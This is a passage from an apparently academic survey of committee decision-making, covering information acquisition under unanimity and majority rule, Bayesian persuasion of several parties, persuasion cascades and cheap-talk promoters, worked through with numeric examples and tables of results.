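- If reports are 90 percent accurate, two good ones give odds of 81 to 1. A committee of two can therefore use unanimity. When the project is good, each member's partner votes yes 90 percent of the time, so each vote usually matters. A member would pay up to 0.3 for a report, where 1 is the gain from a good project.
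- If reports are 60 percent accurate, each good one multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the committee needs eight. Under unanimity, a member's vote matters only if the other seven all have good reports, which happens 3 percent of the time when the project is good. A member would pay only 0.002.

With the weaker reports, a committee of thirty that requires 19 yes votes works better than a unanimous committee of eight. Nineteen good reports and eleven bad ones are as convincing as eight good ones, but each member's vote decides the outcome 15 percent of the time when the project is good. A member would pay about 0.01 for a report, five times as much as in the committee of eight.

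The parties to a joint project can choose how many of them do the research, but usually not how many have a veto. Requiring everyone's consent need not discourage a party from commissioning a study if one good study can settle the matter. But if the decision depends on many weak impressions, each party has little reason under unanimity to form its own carefully.

### Making research worthwhile

One remedy is to demand more evidence than the group needs. Li and Suen describe a 2001 paper in which Li shows that committing to such a standard can encourage effort. In the model, everyone sees the evidence, and each member chooses how much effort to put into making part of it more precise. If the group already leans strongly toward launching, better evidence will rarely change its decision, so members have little reason to produce it. A higher standard makes the decision closer, so better evidence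 is more likely to change it.

Raising the standard slightly can make better evidence much more valuable to each member. Suppose a good and a bad project are equally likely, and missing a good one is twice as bad as launching a bad one. The evidence is a score that averages 1 for good projects and 0 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The group does best if it launches when the score is above −0.19. Raising the cutoff to 0 increases the expected loss from mistakes by only 1 percent for the same evidence, but it makes a small improvement in the evidence 24 percent more valuable to each member.

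This gives some support to demanding rules when a group is too eager. But if the group leans against the project, the same reasoning supports a lower standard, and unanimity would make matters worse. Li and Suen also warn that too high a standard eventually weakens the incentive, and they find the extreme caution of unanimity hard to justify. A veto doesn't make the commitment credible either, because if the score comes out at −0.1, all the members will want to launch and no one will use a veto to defend the standard.

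In *Information Acquisition in Committees*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) let the designer choose any rule that turns members' reports into a decision, but nobody can see who has done the research. They show that the designer can get n members to do research and also make the best use of their reports only if the nth report improves the decision by at least its cost to one member. In the three-firm example, that cost can be at most 0.084. It is often best to involve more members than this condition allows and deliberately make less than the best use of some of their reports.

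Their strangest result is about weak evidence, where the group should launch only if every report is good. Suppose two firms can each get a report that is 70 percent accurate, and the project earns each firm +1 or −3 with equal probability. Launching only when both reports are good makes a report worth (0.49 − 3 × 0.09)/2 = 0.11 to each firm. If a report costs 0.12, each firm would rather say "bad" without looking. But suppose the designer also launches the project 5 percent of the time when both firms say "bad". A firm that says "bad" without looking then risks causing a bad launch, so both firms find a report worth getting. The decision is then worth about 0.08 to each firm, not counting the cost of the reports, compared with zero if neither looks.

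Parties with vetoes couldn't use this scheme. If both reports were bad, either firm would block the launch, so the threat would fail. The firms would also refuse to join, since each would pay 0.12 for a decision worth 0.08. Gerardi and Yariv's designer doesn't count the members' costs, which makes sense for a chief executive hiring advisers but not for partners who pay for their own research.

Asking for reports one at a time is more promising. Gershkov and Szentes (2009) show in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* that the best scheme for people with identical preferences is to ask each of them, in random order, to do the research and report the result, without telling them how many people came before or what those people reported.

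A mediator can solve the problem of the three firms facing a price of 0.1 by asking two of them first and approaching the third only if those two disagree. On average, the firms then buy 2.42 reports instead of 3. A firm's report matters only if the other two would disagree, and in that case the mediator always asks for it. Being asked therefore makes it more likely that the report matters, which raises its value to the firm from 0.084 to 0.104, above the price, so the firm buys it. Each of the three expects 0.20 after costs, compared with an average of 0.17 when one firm buys a report for everyone.

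The secrecy is essential because a firm that knew it was first would value its report at only 0.084 and would refuse to buy it. Requiring unanimity does no harm here, because the firms have the same interests and will all accept the mediator's recommendation.

The parties could also split the cost of a single public study. Eliaz and Eilat analyze this case in *Collective Information Acquisition*, assuming that each party privately knows how its own payoff depends on the state. They find that this private information and the parties' freedom to vote as they like after seeing the result both distort the choice of study.

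### Choosing who does the research

Unanimity looks better if a designer can choose the members as well as the rule. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that more polarized committees acquire more information under a given rule. The best committee for the designer uses unanimity and has one moderate member who casts the decisive vote. The others are extremely opposed to that member and provide information. This helps someone appointing a panel, but partners in a joint venture are rarely chosen because their preferences conflict.

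Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, reaches a different conclusion when a lobbyist who wants the project approved can also supply evidence. The members agree that good projects should pass and bad ones shouldn't, but some need more convincing than others. Akkar proves that letting the most demanding member decide alone is at least as good as any other simultaneous voting rule, including unanimity. She approves no more bad projects and rejects no more good ones than the committee would under another rule, and no member spends more on research. The lobbyist gives her enough evidence that she has no reason to do her own research, and the other members do none either. If the other members always consented when she did, a unanimous vote would have the same result.

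### Experiments with paid information

Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2017), in *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, tested the free-rider problem with students in Mexico City. Groups of three or seven played the jar-guessing game from the previous section, but members had to pay to see a ball, whose color matched the jar's two times in three. The price varied randomly from 1 to 100 points, and a correct group decision earned every member 1,000. Members couldn't talk, but they could abstain. Under unanimity, the group chose the status quo color unless at least one member voted for the other color and nobody voted against it, so an abstention didn't count as a veto.

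| Group and rule | Share buying, predicted | Share buying, observed | Correct decisions, predicted | Correct decisions, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, majority | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 7, majority | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 3, unanimity | 0.44–0.46 | 0.27 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.56 |
| 7, unanimity | 0.22–0.25 | 0.27 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.56 |

As the theory predicts, subjects bought less information under unanimity and their groups made worse decisions, but the differences were modest. The gap in buying was 6 percentage points, about as large as the standard error of each figure, so the experiment is only weak evidence that unanimity discourages buying information. Group size made no difference to buying, although the theory predicts a large effect.

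More surprisingly, people often voted without information. In theory, uninformed members should abstain under majority rule and never vote for the status quo under unanimity. But more than 60 percent of them voted under majority rule. Under unanimity, where one vote for the status quo is a veto, 29 percent of uninformed members in groups of three and 20 percent in groups of seven voted for it. If members voted independently, these rates would produce at least one uninformed veto in about half of the groups of three and two-thirds of the groups of seven.

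Elbittar and colleagues suggest that some people treat a hunch as if it were evidence. They estimate that about 40 percent of subjects did so in three of the four treatments, but only 10 percent did in groups of seven under unanimity. Subjects generally bought less information than the theory predicts. A failure to understand what other people's votes reveal wouldn't explain this, because people who made that mistake would buy more than predicted.

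*Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* reports experiments in which unanimity did better than majority rule. The experiments compared people who fixed the amount of information in advance with people who gathered it bit by bit. Groups using majority rule made especially hasty and inaccurate decisions. Gathering information bit by bit left subjects better off, particularly under unanimity. A likely reason is that one unconvinced member can keep the group looking under unanimity but not under majority rule.

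## How much can a promoter achieve by choosing the evidence each party sees?

The parties in the previous section did their own research, but often only the promoter has the data or expertise to do it. For example, a company's research department may be the only one able to test its invention, and it needs the other departments to agree before the company can use it. The promoter also wants the project launched whether or not it is good.

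Suppose the promoter can choose any test, the parties see which test she chose, and she must report the result truthfully. She still has quite a lot of power over them, even though they understand what she is doing.

### One party

A project has a 30 percent chance of being good. It gives the party a payoff of +1 if good and −1 if bad, so the party consents if it thinks the project is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The party refuses if it sees no evidence, and consents 30 percent of the time if it sees the result of a perfect test.

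The promoter can do better with a test that passes every good project and 3/7 of the bad ones. Out of 100 projects, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. A project that passes is therefore good with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the party to consent, so the party consents 60 percent of the time.

In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011), the paper that gave the method its name, a prosecutor gets a judge to convict 60 percent of defendants, although the judge knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. The judge isn't making a mistake, because Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs be right on average.

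No truthful test can win consent for more than 60 percent of projects, because only 30 in 100 are good and the party would refuse unless at least half of those that pass were good. The best test leaves the party indifferent between consenting and refusing when a project passes. If the party strictly preferred to consent, the promoter could let a few more bad projects through. The party's expected payoff is therefore zero, the same as with no evidence, whereas a perfect test would raise it to 0.3.

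The party can't credibly insist on a perfect test, because if the promoter offers a test that lets through only a few bad projects, the party does better by consenting after a pass than by refusing. It can gain by sending a negotiator who is harder to please. If a party loses ℓ from a bad project, good projects must be at least ℓ times as common as bad ones among those that pass, so the highest launch probability is 0.3 × (1 + 1/ℓ). With a negotiator whose ℓ is 9, the probability that a project is bad and passes would be only 0.033, out of the 0.7 probability that it is bad, and the party that sent him would expect 0.3 − 0.033 = 0.267. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, describe this as a trade-off between control and information.

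### Two parties with separate payoffs

Now suppose that two parties must consent. Each gains 1 with probability 0.3 and loses 1 with probability 0.7, independently of the other.

If each party's evidence can depend only on its own payoff, the promoter gives each party the test from the one-party case. Each test passes with probability 0.6, so the project goes ahead with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Neither party learns anything about its own payoff from the other's consent.

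If the evidence can depend on both payoffs, the promoter can give each party a test that always passes when at least one party would gain. When both would lose, each test passes with probability 3/7, independently of the other, so both pass with probability 9/49.

| Who gains | Probability | Probability of this case and a launch, evidence on own payoff | Probability of this case and a launch, evidence on both payoffs |
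|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Only the first | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Only the second | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Under the second scheme, the project launches and the first party gains with probability 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, and it launches and the first party loses with probability 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. The first party is therefore indifferent and consents, as does the second party for the same reason. As before, the probability of launch cannot exceed 0.60, because the first party gains with probability at most 0.30 and must gain in at least half of all launches.

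The difference comes entirely from projects that help one party and hurt the other. The promoter launches all of them under the second scheme, because each party can't tell which ones hurt it and accepts those to get the ones that help it. The parties gain nothing on average under either scheme.

With more than two parties, the promoter can no longer reach 0.60. Because the parties are alike, she does best by launching the projects with the most winners, then adding projects with fewer winners until the average party is indifferent.

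| Parties | Each learns its own payoff | Best evidence on own payoff | Best evidence on all payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.006 | 0.21 |

In a very large group, almost every project benefits about 30 percent of the parties. The promoter needs at least half of them to gain on average, so she almost never gets a launch, however she designs the evidence.

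### Parties who differ and whose payoffs are linked

Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, analyze the general problem. Each party gains 1 or loses ℓ, and ℓ differs from party to party. Bardhi and Guo call ℓ the party's threshold of doubt, and a party with a higher ℓ is more demanding. All the parties have the same chance of gaining, and none would consent without evidence. Their payoffs may be linked, but one party's gain never makes another's less likely.

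In general persuasion, a party's evidence can depend on everyone's payoffs, while in individual persuasion it can depend only on that party's own. For example, an industry body seeking approval from several regulators might give all of them a comprehensive study (general persuasion) or give each one a report on its own area (individual persuasion).

Under general persuasion, a party consents if the probability of a launch from which it gains is at least ℓ times the probability of a launch from which it loses. The promoter always launches a project that benefits everyone, since this makes all the parties more willing to consent. No party becomes sure that it gains. If one did, the promoter could also launch a few projects that hurt only that party, which would raise the probability of a launch and make the others more willing to consent.

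The most demanding parties end up indifferent, and only the more lenient ones can gain. Suppose, for example, that a project is either good for both of two parties, with probability 0.3, or bad for both, and that their thresholds are 1 and 2. The promoter has to satisfy the stricter party, so the project goes ahead with probability 0.3 × (1 + 1/2) = 0.45. The stricter party's expected payoff is 0.3 − 2 × 0.15 = 0. The other party loses only 1 from a bad project, so its expected payoff is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. It would have expected 0 if it had faced the promoter alone, so it benefits from the stricter party's veto.

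When payoffs are less closely linked, the lenient party's expected payoff can depend on which of several equally effective policies the promoter chooses. In one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, three parties each gain with probability 0.9, independently, and their thresholds are 20, 15 and about 10. Several policies give the promoter a launch probability of 0.91. The two stricter parties have an expected payoff of zero under all of them, but the third party's ranges from zero to about 0.02. If each party instead sees evidence about its own payoff, the launch probability is 0.90 and all three have an expected payoff of zero.

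### Why the most demanding party gets the best evidence

Individual persuasion is more complicated because each party learns about its own payoff both from its own test and from the others' consent. If payoffs are independent, the others' consent is uninformative, and each party gets the test it would get if only its consent were needed. If the parties always gain or lose together, the promoter can persuade the most demanding party and have the rest consent whatever their own payoffs are.

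Between these extremes, Bardhi and Guo find that the promoter may give a party more information than is needed to win its consent. In their example, three parties have thresholds of 41, 40 and 39. All three gain with probability 0.24, all three lose with probability 0.72, and mixed cases make up the remaining 0.04. The best individual tests always pass when the party would gain. When it would lose, they pass with probability 0.64 for the most lenient party, 0.61 for the next and 0 for the strictest, which therefore learns its payoff exactly.

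Its consent then proves that it gains. The others very likely gain too, so they can accept much weaker tests of their own. Bardhi and Guo call such a party an information guard. The payoffs below follow from their numbers.

| Evidence | Chance of a launch | Strictest party expects | Each of the others expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every party learns its own payoff | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Best individual persuasion | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0 |
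| Best general persuasion | 0.255 | 0 | 0 |

The promoter hardly cares which kind of evidence she may use, since the launch probability changes by less than one percentage point. But the strictest party gets almost everything it could hope for under individual persuasion and nothing under general persuasion. The promoter fully informs that party because this makes a launch slightly more likely than giving all three parties equally accurate tests, which would yield a launch probability of at most 0.248.

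There is always a best plan in which the accuracy of a party's test rises with its threshold, so the strictest party gets the most accurate test. Suppose instead that a lenient party had a more accurate test than a strict one. The promoter could swap the two tests without losing anyone's consent. The strict party consented on the less accurate test, so it would also consent on the more accurate one, and a test that satisfied the strict party would also satisfy the lenient one.

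Bardhi and Guo show that this plan divides the parties into at most three groups, any of which may be empty. The most demanding parties learn their payoffs fully, those in the middle learn something, and the most lenient rubber-stamp. With the same probabilities but thresholds of 31, 30 and 24, the tests pass losing parties with probability 0.003, 0.52 and 1 respectively, so nobody is quite fully informed and the most lenient party rubber-stamps. Only the most demanding and most lenient parties can expect to gain. The demanding ones gain because the promoter uses them to reassure the others, and the lenient ones gain because the others' consent gives them more assurance than they require.

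The promoter gives some parties full information only when the project has at least three parties. Making one party's test stricter than necessary prevents some launches, but it reassures all the others, so the promoter can loosen their tests and recover those launches. With only one other party, she doesn't recover enough to justify the stricter test.

It also requires a moderate link between payoffs. Bardhi and Guo work this out for a large group with equal thresholds, in which each party's payoff matches the project's hidden overall quality with probability λ. If ℓ is 4, everyone gets the same imperfect test when λ is at most 0.8, and nobody gains. Somewhat above 0.8, a few parties learn their payoffs fully, one gets partial information, and the rest approve without any evidence of their own. When λ is close to 1, one party's good but imperfect test is enough to reassure everyone else.

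These results give demanding parties a reason to ask for evidence that concerns only their own interests. The promoter always does at least as well with general evidence, and lenient parties can prefer either. Separate tests protect a party only if there is a limit on what its test may depend on. Under unanimity, if each test may depend on everybody's payoffs, the promoter can achieve everything with separate tests that she can achieve with one joint study. The two-party example used tests of this kind.

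It makes no difference whether the parties see one another's results, or whether they vote at the same time or in turn, because under unanimity each party should vote as if all the others had consented.

### When the parties have to be persuaded to look

So far, reading the evidence has taken a party no effort. A board member who has to work through a 200-page proposal may prefer to reject it unread or to trust a colleague who has read it. In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) study a promoter who has a detailed report on the project. Reading it takes effort that lowers a party's payoff by c, but the party learns exactly whether it would gain or lose from the project. The promoter can't change the report's accuracy, but she can choose who sees it and in what order.

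Suppose the project gives a party +1 or −1, and reading the evidence lowers its payoff by 0.3. A party that gains with probability p expects 2p − 1 if it consents without reading, and p − 0.3 if it reads and consents only when it would gain. When a party decides alone, its behavior depends on p.

- Below 0.3, it is a hard-core opponent, which neither consents nor reads.
- Between 0.3 and 0.5, it is a mellow opponent, which refuses to consent unread but is willing to read.
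- Between 0.5 and 0.7, it is a moderate ally. It would like to read the report, but it consents without it, so the promoter doesn't offer it.
- Above 0.7, it is a champion, which consents and can't be bothered to read.

Suppose a mellow opponent has p = 0.4, a hard-core opponent has p = 0.28, and any project that benefits the hard-core opponent also benefits the mellow one. The promoter gives the report to the mellow opponent, who finds 40 percent of the time that the project benefits them. When that happens, the hard-core opponent gains with probability 0.28/0.4 = 0.7, and so consents without reading the report. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The project goes ahead with probability 0.4, although both parties opposed it at the start.

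The party that does the reading expects 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The hard-core opponent pays nothing and expects 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16, so the party that liked the project more expects less.

The promoter would do worse if the first party were known to be more enthusiastic, because its approval would do less to persuade the hard-core opponent. If the first party gained with probability 0.6, its approval would raise the opponent's chance of gaining only to 0.28/0.6 = 0.47, which isn't enough. If the first party gained with probability 0.8, it wouldn't read the report. In both cases, the project would never go ahead.

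The promoter also does better here with two vetoes than with one, because the hard-core opponent would always refuse if deciding alone. Bardhi and Guo find the opposite in their model, where adding a party never helps the promoter. They attribute the difference to the effort of reading, since their promoter can inform a reluctant party directly and as precisely as she likes. In practice, an extra veto is most likely to help the promoter when it belongs to someone whose judgment the others trust and who is willing to read the evidence.

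Cascades require the parties' payoffs to be linked. If payoffs are independent, the others learn nothing from one party's approval, and each opponent has to read the evidence for itself. If each party's chance of gaining is held fixed, the promoter therefore does at least as well with a group whose payoffs are more closely linked.

### The key member

Larger projects may need the consent of many parties. Caillaud and Tirole give the example of the Airbus A380, for which the company had to convince its board and several governments, and then airlines and airports. The promoter has to decide whom to approach first.

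Suppose five parties gain with probabilities 0.9, 0.65, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.28, and any project that benefits one of them also benefits everyone earlier on the list. Reading still costs 0.3. The promoter needs a reader whose approval will convince the last party. If the reader gains with probability p, then the last party gains with probability 0.28/p once the reader approves. This must be at least 0.5, so p can be at most 0.56. Of the parties that meet this condition, the promoter prefers the third because it is the most likely to approve. If it does, all the others consent without reading, so the project goes ahead with probability 0.5.

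Caillaud and Tirole call this party the informational pivot. It is neither the promoter's strongest supporter, whose approval would not sway the others, nor the most reluctant party, who here would never read the report.

The third party's approval raises the last party's chance of gaining to 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 it needs to consent. If the promoter secretly picks the second party as the reader 40 percent of the time and the third party 60 percent of the time, and reveals only that the reader approved, the last party's chance of gaining falls to exactly 0.5. It still consents, and the launch probability rises to 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.56.

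The promoter can raise the launch probability further by sometimes having nobody read the report. Suppose two parties each gain with probability 0.4, or 0.7 if the other gains. With an ordinary cascade, the launch probability is 0.4. Suppose instead that, with probability 5/7, she secretly asks one of them, chosen at random, to read the report, and otherwise asks both to consent without reading it. A party asked to consent without reading the report agrees because it thinks the other is likely enough to have read it. The launch probability rises to 5/7 × 0.4 + 2/7 ≈ 0.57.

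This second trick is fragile, as Caillaud and Tirole acknowledge. If the two parties talk before voting, they will find out whether either has read the report, and if neither has, both will refuse. An ordinary cascade doesn't have this weakness, because the party that consents without reading the report already assumes that the other party read it and approved.

### What the promoter gains when she needs only a majority

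A promoter who doesn't need everyone's consent can choose evidence that leads some parties to outvote the others. In Alonso and Câmara's example, three voters decide by majority on a project that gives one of them +1.1 and each of the other two −1, and each voter is equally likely to be the winner. The promoter runs a public test that identifies one of the losers. Each of the other two then has an even chance of being the winner and an expected payoff of +0.05, so they outvote the known loser. The project always passes, even though each voter's expected payoff before the test is −0.3.

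The project would never pass under unanimity. The three payoffs always add up to −0.9, so whatever the evidence, at least one voter expects to lose and vetoes it. More generally, Alonso and Câmara prove that, compared with having no evidence, a promoter's public evidence never leaves anyone worse off under unanimity and never leaves a majority better off under simple majority rule.

Voters can prefer unanimity even if they would all agree once they knew the facts. Suppose a project has a 0.3 probability of being good, in which case each of three voters gains 1. If it is bad, they lose 1, 2 and 3. Under majority rule, the promoter only needs a test that satisfies the second voter, so the project passes with probability 0.45 and the voters' expected payoffs are 0.15, 0 and −0.15. Under unanimity, the test must also satisfy the third voter, which lowers the probability of passing to 0.40 and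 raises the expected payoffs to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.

Majority rule is weaker still when the promoter can send each party a private message that depends on everyone's payoffs. Bardhi and Guo show that she can then get any project through with near certainty if she needs fewer than all the votes. Suppose she needs two votes out of three. She almost always recommends that all three parties vote yes. In the rare cases when she recommends it to exactly two, the project is almost always good for everyone. A party told to vote yes knows that its vote matters only in those rare cases, so it votes yes. The promoter can't do this under unanimity, because then each party's vote matters whenever the project would go ahead.

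This result relies on people reasoning carefully about events that almost never happen, so it is better treated as a warning than as a prediction. It also weakens if people lose something personally by supporting the project. In that case, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) find in *Pivotal persuasion* that private messages still help the promoter under majority rule, but that she can't make approval certain if no voter deciding alone and without evidence would support the project.

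### How often do promoters have to be truthful?

The promoter needs a test that the parties can see and a result that she can't falsify. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same whether she must disclose every result or can hide some, provided that everyone knows which test she ran.

In several settings, promoters come close to having to choose a test in advance and reveal its result. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, and drug companies must submit their trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. In a public taste test, everyone sees the result. Bardhi and Guo add research departments, which design their tests before they know how good an invention is, and industry bodies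 whose disclosure rules cover all future projects.

Most of these settings have an outside authority or a standing rule, but the promoter of a single joint venture may have neither. She can commission three market studies and show her partners only the most favorable one. If they don't know about the other two, they can't draw the right conclusion from her silence. They are safer if they hire the consultant together. Individual persuasion requires even more, because each party also has to know how strict the others' tests are. Bardhi and Guo note that if each party sees only its own test, the promoter will secretly loosen any fully revealing test, so no party can rely on a perfectly informed one to block a bad project.

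If the promoter can lie about what she found, she can't do better than 0.60 in the one-party example and may do much worse. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication can gain her more than full commitment does.

The promoter also has to be the party's only source of information. Suppose that after a pass, the party in that example can pay 0.3 to find out for certain whether the project is good. At a belief of 0.5, consenting at once is worth nothing, while checking first is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the party checks and the project goes ahead only when it is good. To prevent the check, the promoter has to offer a test accurate enough that a pass raises the party's belief to 0.7. The launch probability is then 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 instead of 0.60, and the party expects 0.17 instead of zero without paying for a check.

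## What can a promoter achieve if she may lie about what she found?

In the previous section's first example, the promoter got 60 percent of projects launched although only 30 percent were good. This worked because she had to report the test result truthfully. Suppose instead that only she sees the result and can report whatever she likes. She gains from every launch, so she always reports a pass. The party knows this, ignores the report, and refuses.

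The argument is general, as Guo and Shmaya explain in *Costly miscalibration* (2021). If some messages won consent more often than others, the promoter would send only the most effective ones. The party would then have to be willing to consent after every message it receives, so it would also be willing to consent with no evidence, and by assumption it isn't.

A promoter is more believable if she too loses from a bad project, even slightly. Suppose she gains 1 from a good project and loses 0.01 from a bad one. She runs a perfect test and proposes only the good projects, so the party accepts them, and the 30 percent of projects that are good go ahead. If she instead gains 0.01 from a bad project, she proposes every project, and the party rejects them all, including the good ones.

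### A promoter with a veto

Li and Xu study a promoter who has a stake of this kind and a veto of her own. Their game has four steps.

1. The promoter openly chooses a test, which costs nothing.
2. She sees the result privately and sends the other party a message about it. The message is cheap talk.
3. She proposes the project or forgoes it.
4. If she proposes it, the other party accepts or rejects.

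The project gives the promoter u(θ) and the other party v(θ), where θ is the state. Assume for now that the promoter knows v.

A test is called trustworthy if the promoter never gains by misreporting its result. Only trustworthy tests need to be considered. If the promoter sometimes reports a poor result as a good one, the other party allows for that, and the promoter could get the same outcome by choosing a cruder test and reporting its result honestly. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) uses the same argument for a promoter who gives advice but has no veto.

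A trustworthy test needs only two results. Suppose a test can come out "excellent", "good" or "poor", and the promoter proposes the project after either of the first two. She expects to gain from the project in both cases, so she wants the other party to accept. If it accepted after "excellent" and rejected after "good", she would report "excellent" both times, and the test wouldn't be trustworthy. The other party must therefore respond to both results the same way, so she can merge them into a single "pass". A party willing to accept after each result separately is also willing to accept after the merged one. She can likewise merge all the results after which she doesn't propose the project into a single "fail", which Li and Xu call the null signal.

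The argument still works if the promoter doesn't know the other party's type, because she would always report whichever result persuades more types. It also works if a board can choose how much to invest, provided the promoter's gain or loss is proportional to the investment and a better expected state makes the board invest more. She would then always report the result that attracts the most money.

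Li and Xu suggest this explains why a consultant's report on a business plan usually ends with a clear recommendation for or against it. That may be part of the reason, but a busy board would want a clear recommendation even from a consultant it trusted completely.

With two results, choosing a test means choosing the set A of states that pass. If G is the distribution of θ, the promoter maximizes

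∫_A u(θ) dG(θ)

subject to two conditions:

- ∫_A v(θ) dG(θ) ≥ 0, so that the other party accepts after a pass, and
- ∫_{not A} u(θ) dG(θ) ≤ 0, so that the promoter does not want to propose the project after a fail.

The second condition arises because the promoter can lie. If she expected to gain from a launch after a fail, she would report a pass and propose the project anyway. She can also choose never to propose, which gives her zero.

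### Why it can pay to learn less

Suppose a chief executive wants her board to approve a business plan. The plan's profit θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The chief executive's payoff is θ and the board's is θ − 0.6, because the board could earn 0.6 by investing the money elsewhere.

If the chief executive learns θ exactly, she wants to launch whenever it is positive, and she will claim whatever makes the board most likely to agree. So the board can infer only that θ is between 0 and 1. It expects a profit of 0.5, which is 0.1 less than it needs, and rejects the plan.

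Now suppose she commissions a test that shows only whether θ is above 0.2. After a pass, the average profit is 0.6, so the board breaks even and accepts. After a fail, θ lies between −1 and 0.2 and averages −0.4, so she does not want to propose the plan and has no reason to lie. The board accepts the plan with probability 0.4, and her expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

This is close to the 0.25 she would get if she could launch every profitable plan without asking the board. By choosing not to find out whether θ is between 0 and 0.2, she gives up plans that would add only 0.01 to her average payoff, and the board can then trust her about the rest.

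The table shows what happens if the board needs a different profit.

| Profit the board needs | Chief executive's payoff if she learns θ | Best cutoff for the test | Chance of a launch | Her payoff with the best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Li and Xu measure the value of committing to a test by the difference between the two payoff columns. The difference can't be negative, because the chief executive could always choose a test that shows only whether she would gain. She gets most of the benefit. In the last three rows the board only breaks even, although it would gain if it could see θ for itself.

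To learn less in practice, the promoter has to ask a narrow question. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) gives the example of a customer survey that asks whether a person's income is above or below average. A chief executive could ask a consultant whether a plan will beat a stated profit target, and agree not to see the underlying forecast.

### Promoters who are too eager

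Learning less doesn't always work. Suppose θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 1, so the plan looks better from the start, and the board approves only if it expects a profit of at least 0.8. The best candidate is then a test that passes plans above 0.6, since those average 0.8. But plans that fail still average 0.05, so the chief executive wants to launch them too and reports a pass whatever the result. The board therefore ignores her report and rejects the plan.

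No other test would help her. The average of u over all states is what she would get by launching the project without any research. Subtracting the condition about failed states from this average turns it into

∫_A u(θ) dG(θ) ≥ E[u(θ)].

The test must be worth at least as much to her as launching every project without testing it. Here, launching without testing would be worth 0.25 to her, and the best test the board would accept is worth only 0.21.

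This inequality, which comes from a step in Li and Xu's proofs, implies that when the promoter knows the other party's payoff function, being able to lie either leaves her expected payoff unchanged or reduces it to zero. If the test she would choose when required to report truthfully satisfies the inequality, she can use it even though she is able to lie. If it doesn't, neither does any other test that the other party would accept, because they are all worth less to her. In the example, if the board needed 0.75, she would expect 0.25, the same as if she had to report truthfully. If it needed slightly more, she would get nothing.

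Promoters lose everything when they would like to launch the project without evidence but face a party that would refuse to. If launching without evidence would give the promoter zero or less on average, she can always use the test that would be best for her if she had to report truthfully. A promoter who doubts her own project is therefore better able to persuade others.

### Gaining from a lower payoff

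A promoter can therefore benefit when some of her payoffs fall. In Li and Xu's example, θ is again uniform between −1 and 1, and ε is a small positive number.

| State | Promoter's original payoff | Promoter's reduced payoff | Other party's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 0 and ½ | 1 + 2ε | 1 + 2ε | −(1 + ε) |
| Above ½ | 1 + 2ε | 1 − 2ε | −(1 + ε) |

With the original payoffs, the two sides disagree about every state. The other party accepts only if negative states are more common than positive ones among the states that pass the test. But then positive states are more common among those that fail, so the promoter would want to propose the project after a fail too. The other party therefore can't trust her report of any test, and she gets zero.

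With the reduced payoffs, she can use a test that passes states between −(1 + ε)/2 and ½. The other party breaks even, because the negative part of this range is longer than the positive part by a factor of exactly 1 + ε. Since θ has density ½, the promoter expects

½ × [½(1 + 2ε) − ½(1 + ε)] = ε/4.

After a fail, the same calculation gives her

½ × [½(1 − 2ε) − ½(1 − ε)] = −ε/4,

so she forgoes the project. The reduction lowers the value of launching everything unseen from ε to 0, and a test worth ε/4 is then good enough to be trustworthy.

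The promoter never suffers the reduction, since she doesn't propose the project when θ is above ½. She might therefore create the reduction herself, for example by signing a contract to pay a penalty if the project goes ahead and θ is above ½. This would work only if a court or an auditor could observe the state after the launch. She would also be penalizing herself in some of the states she likes best, which few promoters would think of doing.

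### Which projects pass the best test

To find the best test in general, let u(θ) = θ, so that higher states are better for the promoter. Some states she likes make the other party less willing to accept. Let η be how much of her own payoff she would give up to raise the other party's payoff by one unit. Passing a state is then worth θ + ηv(θ) to her, so the best test passes the states where this sum is positive.

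To see why, call this set A* and suppose that η is set so that the other party breaks even on it. For any other set A that the other party would accept,

∫_A θ dG ≤ ∫_A [θ + ηv(θ)] dG ≤ ∫_{A*} [θ + ηv(θ)] dG = ∫_{A*} θ dG.

The first step holds because the other party doesn't lose on A. The second holds because A* contains every state in which the sum is positive, and the last holds because the other party breaks even on A*. η is a Lagrange multiplier, and it is zero if the other party would accept every project that the promoter likes. The promoter still has to check that she wouldn't want to propose after a fail.

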